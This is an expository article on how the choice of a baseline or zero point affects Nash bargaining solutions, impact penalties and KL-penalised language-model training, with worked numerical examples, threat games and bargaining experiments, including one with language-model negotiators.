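# Choosing the baseline in bargaining, impact penalties and reference policies

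## What a baseline does in an objective

An objective is the quantity that a decision procedure tries to maximize, such as the joint benefit of a deal or the score of a warehouse robot. A baseline, or zero point, is the outcome, state or policy from which an objective measures gains, losses or departures. Many objectives do not need a baseline. Others cannot determine a decision without one, and changing the baseline can change the decision.

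Nash bargaining, impact penalties and KL penalties all need a baseline. Nash bargaining is a rule from bargaining theory for choosing among the deals that several parties could strike. AI safety researchers add an impact penalty to a machine's goal so that the machine does not damage things its designers forgot to mention. A KL penalty, used in training language models, similarly keeps the trained model close to an earlier one.

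### The three objectives

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Game theorists use it for people, firms and countries. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. The state is a description of the world at a given moment. The agent takes an action in each state, and a reward scores the result. A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the vocabularies of the two fields term by term. For example, what game theorists call a mixed strategy is a policy.

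A language model fits the same scheme. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The reward arrives only when the response is complete. The policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.

| Setting | Maximise | Zero point |
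|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | Π (u_i − d_i) | the disagreement point d |
| Impact penalty | R(s_t) − λ·dev(s_t, b_t) | the baseline state b_t |
| KL penalty | E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) | the reference policy π_ref |

In the bargaining formula, u_i is the utility party i would get from a proposed deal, and d_i is the utility it would get without an agreement. The difference, u_i − d_i, is the party's gain from agreeing. The symbol Π means that all the parties' gains are multiplied together, and the rule considers only deals in which nobody's gain is negative. Nash derived the formula from a few axioms that a reasonable solution should satisfy.

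*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes the impact formula as a template that covers most proposals in its field. R(s_t) is the designer's reward for the state at time t. The baseline b_t is the state that s_t is compared with, typically the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure, dev, turns the difference between the two states into a number, and λ sets how heavily that number counts. The rationale is that a designer can describe the task fairly well but will struggle to list everything the machine should leave alone. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on change is a rough substitute for that list.

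In the training formula, r is the reward for a response and E is its average over prompts and over the responses that the policy generates. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the new policy has departed from the reference:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

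To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the new policy than under the reference, then average these logarithms using the new policy's probabilities. If the reference splits evenly between two answers and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the reference also gave them 90% and 10%, it would be zero. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists several purposes for the penalty: keeping the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, preserving variety in the responses, and making the optimisation problem well-posed.

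### Moving the zero

To test whether a baseline matters, we can move the zero point while holding the options fixed and see whether the best option changes. If no move changes it, the baseline has no effect on the choice.

Suppose two parties, one that cares about suffering everywhere and one that cares only about its own surroundings, must choose between option A, which gives them utilities of 2 and 10 above the status quo, and option B, which gives them 4 and 6. Adding the utilities favors A by 12 to 10, but multiplying them favors B by 24 to 20. The figures come from the online discussion of John (2025), *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, an essay about giving many moral outlooks a share in the long-term future.

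The baseline could instead be a far worse outcome. The first party rates it 10,000 points below the status quo, while the second, who cares little about distant disasters, rates it only 2 points below. The gains become 10,002 and 12 under A, and 10,004 and 8 under B. The sum is 10,014 for A and 10,012 for B, so A still leads by 2. The product is about 120,000 for A and 80,000 for B, so A has overtaken B on that measure.

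The reason is that a product responds to proportional changes. From the status quo, switching from A to B doubles the first party's gain and cuts the second party's by 40%, so the product rises. From the disaster, the same switch raises the first party's gain by only 0.02% and cuts the second party's by a third, so the product falls. The result also depends on whose zero falls. If the first party's zero drops by p and the second party's by q, A has the higher product exactly when p is greater than 1 + q/2. The options therefore tie at 48 when both zeros drop by 2, and B stays ahead if only the second party's zero drops, however far.

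Changing the baseline cannot flip the sum's ranking like this, because Σ(u_i − d_i) equals Σu_i − Σd_i, and Σd_i is the same for every option. Moulin adds in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter on ways of combining individual utilities, that the sum is the only collective utility function whose ranking doesn't depend on the baseline. The product's ranking is instead independent of the scale of each party's utility. Tripling the first party's utilities in the example changes the sum's ranking, putting B ahead by 18 to 16, but the product still ranks B first, by 72 to 60. The product therefore avoids the need to compare the parties' units of utility, which the sum requires, but it needs a zero for each party.

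*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) presents the sum of utilities as the utilitarian formula and the Nash product as the formula of the rival contractualist school. It finds that work in decision theory, AI and philosophy has mostly used the sum, often without reflection. Researchers who use the sum rarely have to think about where to set the zero of each utility scale.

The choice of zero can change the outcome even when it looks like a technicality. Moulin imagines a town along a straight road, here one mile long, that must place a public facility. The natural utility for each resident is minus the distance to the facility, but the Nash product is undefined for negative utilities, so the planner must choose a new zero for each resident. The zero could be the resident's utility from a facility a full mile away, or from one at the point on the road farthest from the resident's home. If two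 residents live at the western end and one at the midpoint, the sum of utilities is highest with the facility at the western end under either convention. The Nash product is also highest there if the planner counts from a full mile. If the planner counts from the farthest point, the product is highest with the facility a third of a mile east, because a facility at the western end would give the midpoint resident a utility of zero and make the whole product zero.

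### When a constant drops out

Even in a sum, a constant is harmless only if it counts the same number of times under every option. As *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains, adding a fixed amount to the reward at every step changes an agent's total by that amount times the number of steps. This preserves the ranking of policies if every run has the same length, but may change it if a run ends when the agent reaches its goal. An agent that loses a point per step has a reason to finish quickly, while one that gains a point per step may do better by delaying. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a way to add hints without this side effect. Each step's bonus is the (discounted) difference in "potential" between the new state and the old one, so the intermediate potentials cancel and every policy's total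 from a given start shifts by the same amount.

The same problem arises in population ethics, with lives in place of steps. Critical-level utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it, subtracts a fixed level c from the welfare of each person who exists. This doesn't change how outcomes rank if they all have the same number of people, but it can if the numbers differ. For example, three people at welfare 4 rank above one person at welfare 10 if c is 0 (12 to 10), but below if c is 2 (6 to 8).

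Reinforcement learning also uses "baseline" as a technical term, for a quantity designed to leave the objective unchanged. Policy-gradient training adjusts a policy's parameters to raise expected reward. It samples responses and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward, but usually subtracts a baseline b from the reward first, such as the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a change from measuring how good the outcome was to measuring how good it was compared with what one expected. If two answers earn 100 and 101, the raw rewards push up the likelihood of both almost equally. Subtracting 100.5 makes the worse answer less likely and the better one more likely.

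Han and Hu give a short proof that this leaves the expected update unchanged. The baseline contributes b times the average of ∇log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this is the gradient of the sum of all the response probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and b drops out, provided that b does not depend on the particular response it is subtracted from. However, b does change the variance, which is how much the update varies from one sample to the next. *KL for a KL* (2026) says that subtracting a baseline has contributed to the success of essentially every modern policy-gradient algorithm. But Pan, Draye and Schölkopf point out in *ABC* (2026) that even the usual choice of b, the exact expected reward from a state, can fail to lower the variance.

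A small change to the formula can give the baseline an effect. Training systems often generate responses with a slightly different copy of the policy, then correct the mismatch by weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two copies. Extreme ratios can dominate the update, so engineers cap them. Han and Hu show that with the cap in place, the average is no longer zero in general, and adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update.

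An impact penalty is usually defined with a bend at the baseline, so the baseline's location can change the agent's choice. Suppose the state is the level of a water tank, λ is 1, and dev is the absolute difference between the level and the baseline. The agent chooses between level 3, with a task reward of 5, and level 7, with a task reward of 6. With a baseline of 3, the totals are 5 and 2, so the agent should choose level 3. With a baseline of 7, they are 1 and 6, so it should choose level 7. If dev were instead the level minus the baseline, the baseline would add the same constant to both totals, and level 3 would always win, provided the agent's actions could not move the baseline. A truncated difference, which counts only shortfalls from the baseline, also bends there, so the baseline's location matters for it too.

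The KL objective has two zeros, the zero of the reward and the reference policy, where the divergence is zero. Only the second affects which policy is best. Adding 5 to the reward of every response just adds 5 to the average. Raheja and Pochhi note that the standard model for learning rewards from human comparisons uses only the differences between rewards, so the data don't determine the reward's zero. The reference policy, however, can determine the result completely. If both possible answers earn the same reward, the reward term is equal for every policy, so the best policy is an exact copy of the reference, and a 90–10 reference yields a 90–10 split. When the rewards differ, the best policy reweights the reference's probabilities in favour of the better answers, so the reference still affects the result.

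### Three roles for a baseline

Someone has to choose the baseline, and people choose it for different reasons. It may be a prediction of what will happen if talks fail or the machine does nothing. It may be a safe fallback, a condition people know is tolerable and want to stay near when they are unsure about everything else. Or it may be a standard of what is owed, the position from which a party can fairly ask others to count its gains and losses.

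One outcome can fill all of these roles at once, which makes them easy to confuse. Lindner and colleagues define their baseline as the state that results from a "default" or "safe" policy. For a cleaning robot, doing nothing is plausibly both. But they observe that doing nothing probably ends in a crash when the system is driving a car on a highway. The crash is then a good prediction of what happens if the system does nothing, but an objective should not keep the system close to that outcome.

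Contract law faces a similar problem, because contracts leave gaps that the law fills with default terms. One method is to estimate what the parties would have agreed to if they had considered the matter. In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone argues that the law should not simply approximate that bargain. Stone wants defaults that give the parties a neutral benchmark for later discussions and secure a reasonably just relationship between them. Such defaults are at least partly a standard of what the parties owe each other, whereas the estimate is a prediction.

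Many disputes over baselines come from confusing one role with another. An employer tells a union that a wage cut is still a gain, because without a deal the plant will close. The union replies that its members are entitled to last year's wage. Both may be right, because the employer is measuring from a forecast and the union from an entitlement. Better evidence about the plant's finances would settle only the forecast. Developers can make a similar mistake with a reference policy. They can check directly how the earlier model behaved, but they need separate evidence that this behaviour was safe.

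## The disagreement point in Nash bargaining

Two people who could profit from a deal usually have many deals to choose from, some better for one and some better for the other. Economists long thought that which deal they reached depended on a vague "bargaining ability" (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*). In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) instead assumed that both parties are rational, equally skilled and familiar with each other's preferences. He showed that a few axioms then pick out a single deal, given what each party would get without a deal.

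### Nash's axioms

A bargaining problem is a pair (S, d). S is the set of pairs of utilities that the parties can reach by agreeing, and d is the disagreement point. Nash assumes that S is bounded and convex. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee convexity, because a coin toss between two deals gives expected utilities halfway between those of the two deals.

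A solution is a rule that picks one point from S in every such problem. Nash requires four things of it:

- Scale invariance: recording a party's utilities with a different unit or a different zero does not change the deal.
- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on a deal if another one is better for both.
- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem looking the same, they gain equally.
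- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain deal, and some of the other deals become unavailable, they still choose it.

Scale invariance is compatible with the idea that the baseline matters, because it only concerns the numbers used to represent utilities. If we add 10 to all of a party's utilities, d also rises by 10 and every gain stays the same. Moving d while the utilities of the deals stay fixed changes the gains, so scale invariance doesn't cover it.

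The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the gains over d. To prove this, we choose utility scales so that d is (0, 0) and the point of S with the largest product is (1, 1). No deal in S can have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, S would also contain the line segment from (1, 1) to that deal, and a small step along it would raise the product above 1. So S lies on one side of the line u_1 + u_2 = 2, and we can enclose it in a large symmetric square with one side on that line. If the whole square were available, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). S is a smaller set that still contains (1, 1), so by independence the parties choose (1, 1) from S too.

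In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) replaced Nash's efficiency axiom with the requirement that the deal make each party better off than at the disagreement point, and got the same solution.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, which he values at 12 in total. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, which he values at 6. In the Nash solution, Bill keeps only the box and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Because the objects are indivisible, this deal is at a corner of S, and small changes in d do not change it. If Jack's fallback stays at 6, Bill's can be anything from 9 to 14 without changing the trade. Above 14, the solution gives Bill some chance of keeping the ball too.

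### Splitting a fixed sum

With money there are no lumps, and every change in d counts. Suppose the parties divide a sum T, and each party's utility is the amount it receives. If party 1 receives x_1, the Nash product is

(x_1 − d_1)(T − x_1 − d_2)

Setting the derivative to zero gives x_1 − d_1 = T − x_1 − d_2, so the two gains must be equal. Solving for x_1 gives

x_1 = (T + d_1 − d_2)/2

With T = 100 and d = (0, 0), the parties split the money 50/50. With d = (20, 0), they split it 60/40, because party 1 gets its fallback of 20 plus half of the remaining 80. A party gains half a unit for every unit its own fallback rises or the other's falls, so it may use threats to move d. If both fallbacks rise to 20, the split goes back to 50/50.

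### Other ways to divide the gains

Other solutions also measure gains from d. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got only its fallback. The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain in utility. These two solutions and Nash's agree on how to split a fixed sum of money, but the three can differ when the frontier, the efficient edge of S, is curved.

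Suppose two parties divide one unit of a good. Party 1's utility is its share, x. Party 2's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x), so each extra bit is worth less to it than the last. With d = (0, 0), the Nash solution maximizes x√(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. Each party could gain at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets x equal to √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618. The egalitarian solution is the same point here, but only because the two maximum gains are equal. The table gives the utilities of party 1 and party 2 for three disagreement points.

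| d | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.667, 0.577 | 0.618, 0.618 | 0.618, 0.618 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.733, 0.516 | 0.694, 0.553 | 0.725, 0.525 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.580, 0.648 | 0.558, 0.665 | 0.504, 0.704 |

When party 1's fallback rises by 0.2, party 1 gains 33% of that amount under Nash, 38% under Kalai–Smorodinsky and 53% under the egalitarian solution. The egalitarian solution is also the most sensitive to party 2's fallback. Unlike the other two, it requires us to compare the parties' units of utility. If we double all of party 2's utilities, x rises from 0.618 to 0.828 under the egalitarian solution but doesn't change under the others.

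A rule that ignores d avoids these questions, but it can leave someone below their fallback. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) is about finding a compromise between agents with different values who cannot communicate. One proposal was to rescale everyone's utilities and add them up. Treutlein prefers a bargaining solution because the sum can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had compromised.

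### When one fallback improves

In the table, a party always does better when its fallback improves. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that this holds in general for the best-known solutions. Bossert explains that a better fallback should increase a party's bargaining power, so it should at least not leave the party worse off.

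Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain when one party's fallback rises, and found that the solutions do not generally meet it. With two parties on the frontier it holds automatically, because whatever one gains the other loses, but with three it can fail. Suppose a fraction x of a budget pays for a road that parties 1 and 2 both use, giving each a utility of x, and party 3 gets the remaining 1 − x. With all fallbacks at zero, the Nash product is largest at x = 0.667. If party 1's fallback rises to 0.2, the best x becomes 0.706, which makes party 2 better off and party 3 worse off, though neither's fallback has changed.

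This cannot happen under the egalitarian solution, which gives each party its own fallback plus a common gain. Raising one party's fallback cannot make the common gain larger. Conversely, *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) characterizes the weighted egalitarian solutions, which fix the ratio of the parties' gains, partly by requiring that each party strictly lose when another's fallback rises.

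That characterization also requires the solution to stay the same when d moves in a straight line towards it. This matters when parties reach an interim agreement and then bargain again from there. The Nash solution meets the requirement because the ratio of the two gains stays constant as d moves. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can violate it. In the example with the curved frontier, an interim deal that gives each party a utility of 0.3 raises party 1's final share from 0.618 to 0.641.

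### Finding d in the negotiation

Nash's axioms take the disagreement point d as given. To find it, we need to know what happens while the parties disagree. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied games in which the parties take turns making offers. In one version the parties want to settle because they are impatient, and in the other because the talks might break down. Each version has only one equilibrium in which all threats are credible. That equilibrium approaches a Nash solution as the delay between offers (in the first version) or the chance of breakdown after each refusal (in the second) shrinks to zero, but the two versions call for different disagreement points.

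If the danger in refusing an offer is that talks will break down, d is the payoff after breakdown. Suppose that after each refusal, some outside event ends the talks with probability p, leaving the parties with b_1 and b_2. Otherwise, the party that refused makes the next offer. Each proposer offers just enough that the responder gains nothing by refusing, so the responder's gain over b is 1 − p times the gain it would get as the next proposer. This holds whichever party proposes, so the product of the two parties' gains over b is the same for either party's offer. As p shrinks, the two offers converge on the split where this product is largest. For example, with 100 to divide, b = (20, 0) and p = 10%, party 1 gets 62.1 if it makes the first offer and 57.9 if party 2 does. Both figures approach 60 as p falls.

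When disagreement delays a deal, d is the payoff each side receives while talks continue. In wage bargaining during a strike, according to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, it is what each side receives during the strike. The more patient party also gets a larger share. If one party discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 10%, the patient one gets two thirds of a fixed sum when offers follow each other quickly. When the parties differ in patience, Nash's symmetric formula needs weights for patience as well as a disagreement point.

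Negotiators often face a risk of breakdown and also discount delayed payoffs. If breakdown happens at rate h and gives party i a payoff of b_i, party i discounts at rate ρ_i, and the parties receive nothing during the talks, then d_i = h·b_i/(h + ρ_i). Suppose both parties discount at rate h, and breakdown would give one party 20 and the other nothing. The 20 then counts as 10 in d, and the parties split 100 as 55/45.

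### Outside options as floors

An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation for good. Economists who model wage bargaining commonly use it as the disagreement point d, but in the game of alternating offers it only sets a minimum on the party's share. Suppose the parties would otherwise split 100 equally, and party 1 has an outside option worth 20. Party 1 would not leave a deal worth 50 to collect 20, so the split stays 50/50. If the option is worth 60, party 2 must offer 60 to keep party 1 from leaving, but has no reason to offer more. If the option were the disagreement point instead, party 1 would get 60 with an option worth 20 and 80 with one worth 60.

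The difference also matters in models of business deals. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) analyze how the maker of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it might share revenue. They normally assume that both sides get zero if there is no deal. Even if the specialist could earn a modest profit by licensing a rival's model, zero could still be the right d, because that profit might be too small to make leaving worthwhile.

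The floor result depends on who can leave and when. It assumes that a party can leave only after turning down an offer, so the other party always has a last chance to improve its terms. If a party can also leave after the other refuses its offer, as by hanging up a telephone, there are several equilibria, and in some of them a take-it-or-leave-it threat works. In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) compared the two arrangements in an experiment and found qualified support for the prediction that the first proposer gets more when proposers can leave too. Harsanyi and Selten analyzed a different bargaining game and reached very different conclusions about outside options, a difference that Binmore and colleagues call worrying in their survey.

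Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested the floor prediction against the practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs, and the floor prediction performed well in comparison. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, repeated the test with students in Oslo in 2021 and 2022. In this part of their experiment, 136 students bargained in pairs over 80 units of experimental money, which shrank by 10% after each round without a deal. Each student had an outside option worth 20 or 60. Only the student responding to an offer could take their option, and doing so left the other with nothing. Some students received their options at random, while others earned them through a ten-minute coding task in which the better performers got 60.

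The table shows the responder's average share of the money when the game ended. The predicted column follows from the alternating-offers game, with the options acting as floors.

| Responder's option | Proposer's option | Predicted | Random options | Earned options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 47.4% | 47.9% | 46.9% |
| 20 | 60 | 25% | 51.5% | 41.6% |
| 60 | 20 | 75% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 60 | 75% | 74.5% | 71.3% |

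When both options were worth 20, responders got almost exactly the predicted share. If we instead use the payoffs from the responder's exit as d, the split formula gives the responder 62.5% in that case and 87.5% when the responder's option is worth 60. Both shares are well above what responders received.

The second row fits the theory badly. A proposer with an option worth 60 should keep about three quarters of the money, because a responder who refuses would have to match that option in the next round. Responders got far more than the predicted 25%. People also walked away more often than the theory allows, in 26% of matches with random options and 41% with earned ones. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) describes a similar puzzle across many bargaining experiments, in which people exploit a strong position less than theory predicts.

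Other students in the Oslo experiment bargained over money they had each contributed. Each put in 20 or 60, and the contributions were worth nothing without a deal. In standard theory, they should not affect the split because they give nobody a better fallback. Yet responders who had contributed 20 to the proposer's 60 got 34% of the money when the contributions were earned, compared with 41% when they were assigned at random. Responders who had contributed more than the proposer did not get a correspondingly larger share when contributions were earned. The evidence for the effect is modest (p = 0.07), but it suggests that some people judge a split against what they feel entitled to as well as what they can get elsewhere.

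### Fallbacks and vetoes among language models

When three or more parties vote, the fallback protects all of them only if each one has a veto. Under majority rule, two of three parties can impose a deal that leaves the third below its fallback. Ali (2026) tested both rules with language models in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*. In each game, three copies of one model each represented a different group and were told to get the best payoff for that group. One copy chose the final offer, all three voted on it, and every group received its fallback payoff if the vote failed.

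Ali compared the voting rules using an older model, GPT-4.1, in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted. Each game ran under two message conditions, giving 24 final offers per rule. Fifteen offers passed under majority rule, and every one left a group worse off than its fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited all three groups. The veto prevented harmful deals but seldom led to good ones, even though each game contained a compromise that was better for everyone.

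A later experiment with the model Qwen3-Next-80B shows how agreements failed. In one game, the fallback was worth 41 points to the proposer's group and 42 to each of the others. Another representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60 points. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the representative whose group would get 33 voted no. Of the four available plans, the requested one has the highest Nash product, with gains of 10, 16 and 18 over the fallback. The proposer's offer has a higher point total, 181 to 169, but leaves one group below its fallback.

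The proposer also did badly by its own standard, because it asked for too much and got 41 points rather than 57. A plan worth 57, 47 and 50 was available, and everyone had a reason to accept it. A party that makes the only offer has great bargaining power and only has to give the others slightly more than their fallbacks.

Ali ran 60 such games under unanimity, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies had the same payoffs and the same reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one was shown how many groups would gain under each plan. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 of 60 without these counts to 31 of 60 with them (42 percentage points, 95% interval 19 to 59). The voting rule never changed, so the rise came from the counts. The voters never saw the counts, and they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. The group that stood to lose vetoed the other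 83, although its representative had asked for a mutually beneficial plan in every game.

Even with the counts, the proposer did no better than chance, because two of the four plans benefited everyone and a random choice would have offered one of them half the time. Without the counts, it did much worse than chance. One model played all three roles, the payoffs were known, and there was a single final offer. Ali tested the effect of the counts on actual votes with only one model and only under unanimity, so the effect may not carry over to majority rule, mixed groups of models or open-ended negotiation. The experiment also doesn't show whether the proposer used the counts to predict the votes or just chose a plan marked with a three.

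## Threats that move the disagreement point

In the alternating-offers games, the disagreement point d comes from circumstances the parties take as given, such as their income during a strike. But parties can often choose what they will do if talks fail, and announce it beforehand. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory to cover such threats. In the extended theory, the parties compete over d before they bargain from it.

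### Nash's threat game

The game has two stages. Each party first commits to a threat, an action (or a random mix of actions) that it will take if there is no deal. The expected payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. The parties then agree to the deal given by the Nash solution for that point. Each party foresees this, so it chooses a threat for its effect on the final deal, even one it would hate to carry out. Nash showed that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs, as Abreu and Pearce (2007) recount in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*.

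When the parties divide money, the fallbacks affect the split (T + d_1 − d_2)/2 only through their difference. A threat that would cost its maker c and its target h changes that difference by h − c, which moves (h − c)/2 from the target to the maker. If the threat would cost the target 1,000, the maker gains 500 when its own cost would be zero, 400 when it would be 200, and 50 when it would be 900. The maker therefore gains whenever the threat would hurt the target more than the maker, provided the target can afford the payment. If the parties reach a deal, neither bears the cost of the threat.

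All this assumes that threats are binding. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), Harsanyi explains that players in Nash's cooperative games can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements.

### Threats without commitment

If one party threatens to spend 200 on hurting the other and talks then fail, it saves 200 by not carrying out the threat. A target that expects this has no reason to pay. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, points out that committing to a threat is voluntary in principle, and extends Nash's model to include that choice. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, put the threat game into a negotiation with alternating offers and a risk of breakdown, both with and without commitment. Their results differed from the standard ones, which they could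 recover only with extra assumptions.

Reputation can partly replace commitment. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce study two parties whose actions affect each other in every period until they sign a binding contract. There is a small chance that either party is a stubborn type, which follows a fixed strategy whether or not it benefits. A rational party can imitate a stubborn type by demanding the share it would get in Nash's threat game, accepting nothing less, and taking its threatened action in every period while it waits. When the chance of real stubbornness is close to zero, this guarantees the party almost its full payoff from Nash's game. The party is already inflicting the harm during the talks, as in a strike, so the other side doesn't have to guess whether it would follow through. Abreu and Pearce say that enforcing threats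 is therefore much less of a problem in this repeated setting than in Nash's original game.

One-off negotiations offer no such opportunity. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) tested what happens when a party can do severe damage after talks fail but has no material reason to do it. In their experiment, players A and B had a limited time to split 100 tokens by sending each other proposals, and each had a known payoff if they did not agree. In one condition, B could respond to a failed negotiation by triggering a "nuclear option" that devastated A's payoff and badly damaged B's own. In another, B first had to activate the option, which B could do at any time during or after the talks, and A could see the activation.

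A earned considerably less than in a control condition without the option, but B did not earn significantly more overall. Neither of two predictions fits this result. If both players were selfish and knew it, the option would change nothing, because B would never use it. If B could commit, Nash's theory would usually predict a gain for B at A's expense. Some money was lost because B sometimes triggered the option, but more was lost through bad agreements. The option mainly increased the number of agreements in cases where the two players' payoffs without a deal added up to more than 100 tokens, so any agreement made them poorer as a pair.

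These effects were stronger when B had to activate the option first. Activating it did help B against opponents who were bargaining especially hard, by making them more willing to compromise. The players met only once and only B had the option, so the experiment leaves out reputation and retaliation in kind.

### The CoCo value

With money payments between the parties, Nash's threat game has a simple solution. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split any two-player game into a cooperative part, where both players receive the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive part, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, adds the best result of the cooperative part to the minimax value of the competitive part:

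player 1 gets s/2 + v, and player 2 gets s/2 − v

Here s is the largest total payoff the players can reach. To find v, we take half the difference between player 1's payoff and player 2's in each outcome. Player 1 tries to maximize this number and player 2 tries to minimize it, and v is the most that player 1 can guarantee on average. The competitive part is the contest over threats, because a party's share depends on the difference between the fallbacks.

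In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The table gives the profits of vendor 1 and vendor 2.

| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
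| Vendor 1 at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The largest total is 680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport, so s/2 is 340. The half-differences are 40 and 20 in the top row and 260 and 100 in the bottom row. Vendor 1 prefers the bottom row whatever vendor 2 does, and vendor 2 then prefers the right-hand column, so v is 100. The CoCo value is 440 for vendor 1 and 240 for vendor 2. To reach it, vendor 1 takes the beach, earns 600 and pays 160 to vendor 2 for staying at the airport.

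Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found that the major solutions to two-player games with variable threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, all coincide. They note that this common solution requires binding agreements, side payments and players who are neutral about risk.

The vendors' threats are mild, since each would go to the beach without a deal anyway. In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) give an example where the threat is less natural. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

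| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without a deal, player 1 should always choose Up, and player 2 should respond with Left, for payoffs of 1 and 5. But player 1 can threaten to play Down, which would reduce both payoffs to 0. The largest total is 6 and the minimax value of the half-difference is 0, so the CoCo value gives each player 3. Player 2 pays player 1 2 not to play Down, which player 1 has no reason to play except as a threat. If Down and Left gave player 1 −1 instead of 0, carrying out the threat would hurt player 1 more, and player 1's share would fall from 3 to 2.5.

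Kohlberg and Neyman extend the calculation to any number of players. They work out the same contest between each group and everyone outside it, then average the results over the groups that include a given player, with equal weight for each group size. In an earlier working paper, also titled *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) apply this to a regulator whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. The regulator's position is worth 25% of total output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%, but if approval from either is enough, they are together worth only 8.5%. Punishing unjustified refusals also reduces the regulator's share. If the expected punishment equals half the output lost, a single regulator's position is worth about 6%.

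Kohlberg and Neyman use these figures to estimate how tempted officials will be to demand bribes. A solution used for that purpose should take threats into account. Such a solution is much less attractive as a rule for how people or machines should divide their gains.

### Paying for invented harms

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on the LessWrong forum, objects that if everyone divides gains by the CoCo value, they all have a reason to invent nastier ways to hurt each other, even ones they don't intend to use. If a player invents an option that they are indifferent to using but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, they gain $500 in the next negotiation.

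Kalai and Kalai derive the CoCo value from five axioms, so avoiding this result means dropping at least one. Diffractor drops the axiom that giving a player another option never lowers that player's value. Kalai and Kalai find the axiom natural for an arbiter, who should not punish players for revealing more options. Diffractor's counterexample is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A sensible opponent will swerve if your car never had a steering wheel. Having a steering wheel makes you worse off, because your opponent can then demand that you swerve some of the time.

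The axiom leads to payments for threats. If a player's only possible action is its harshest threat, a sensible opponent would pay to avoid the harm, because the player has no alternative. Under the axiom, adding the player's other actions cannot lower its payoff, so the opponent must pay at least as much even when the player could easily have chosen something harmless. Diffractor rejects this step, because being willing to pay to avoid a harm that nobody chose does not commit the opponent to paying when the harm is deliberate.

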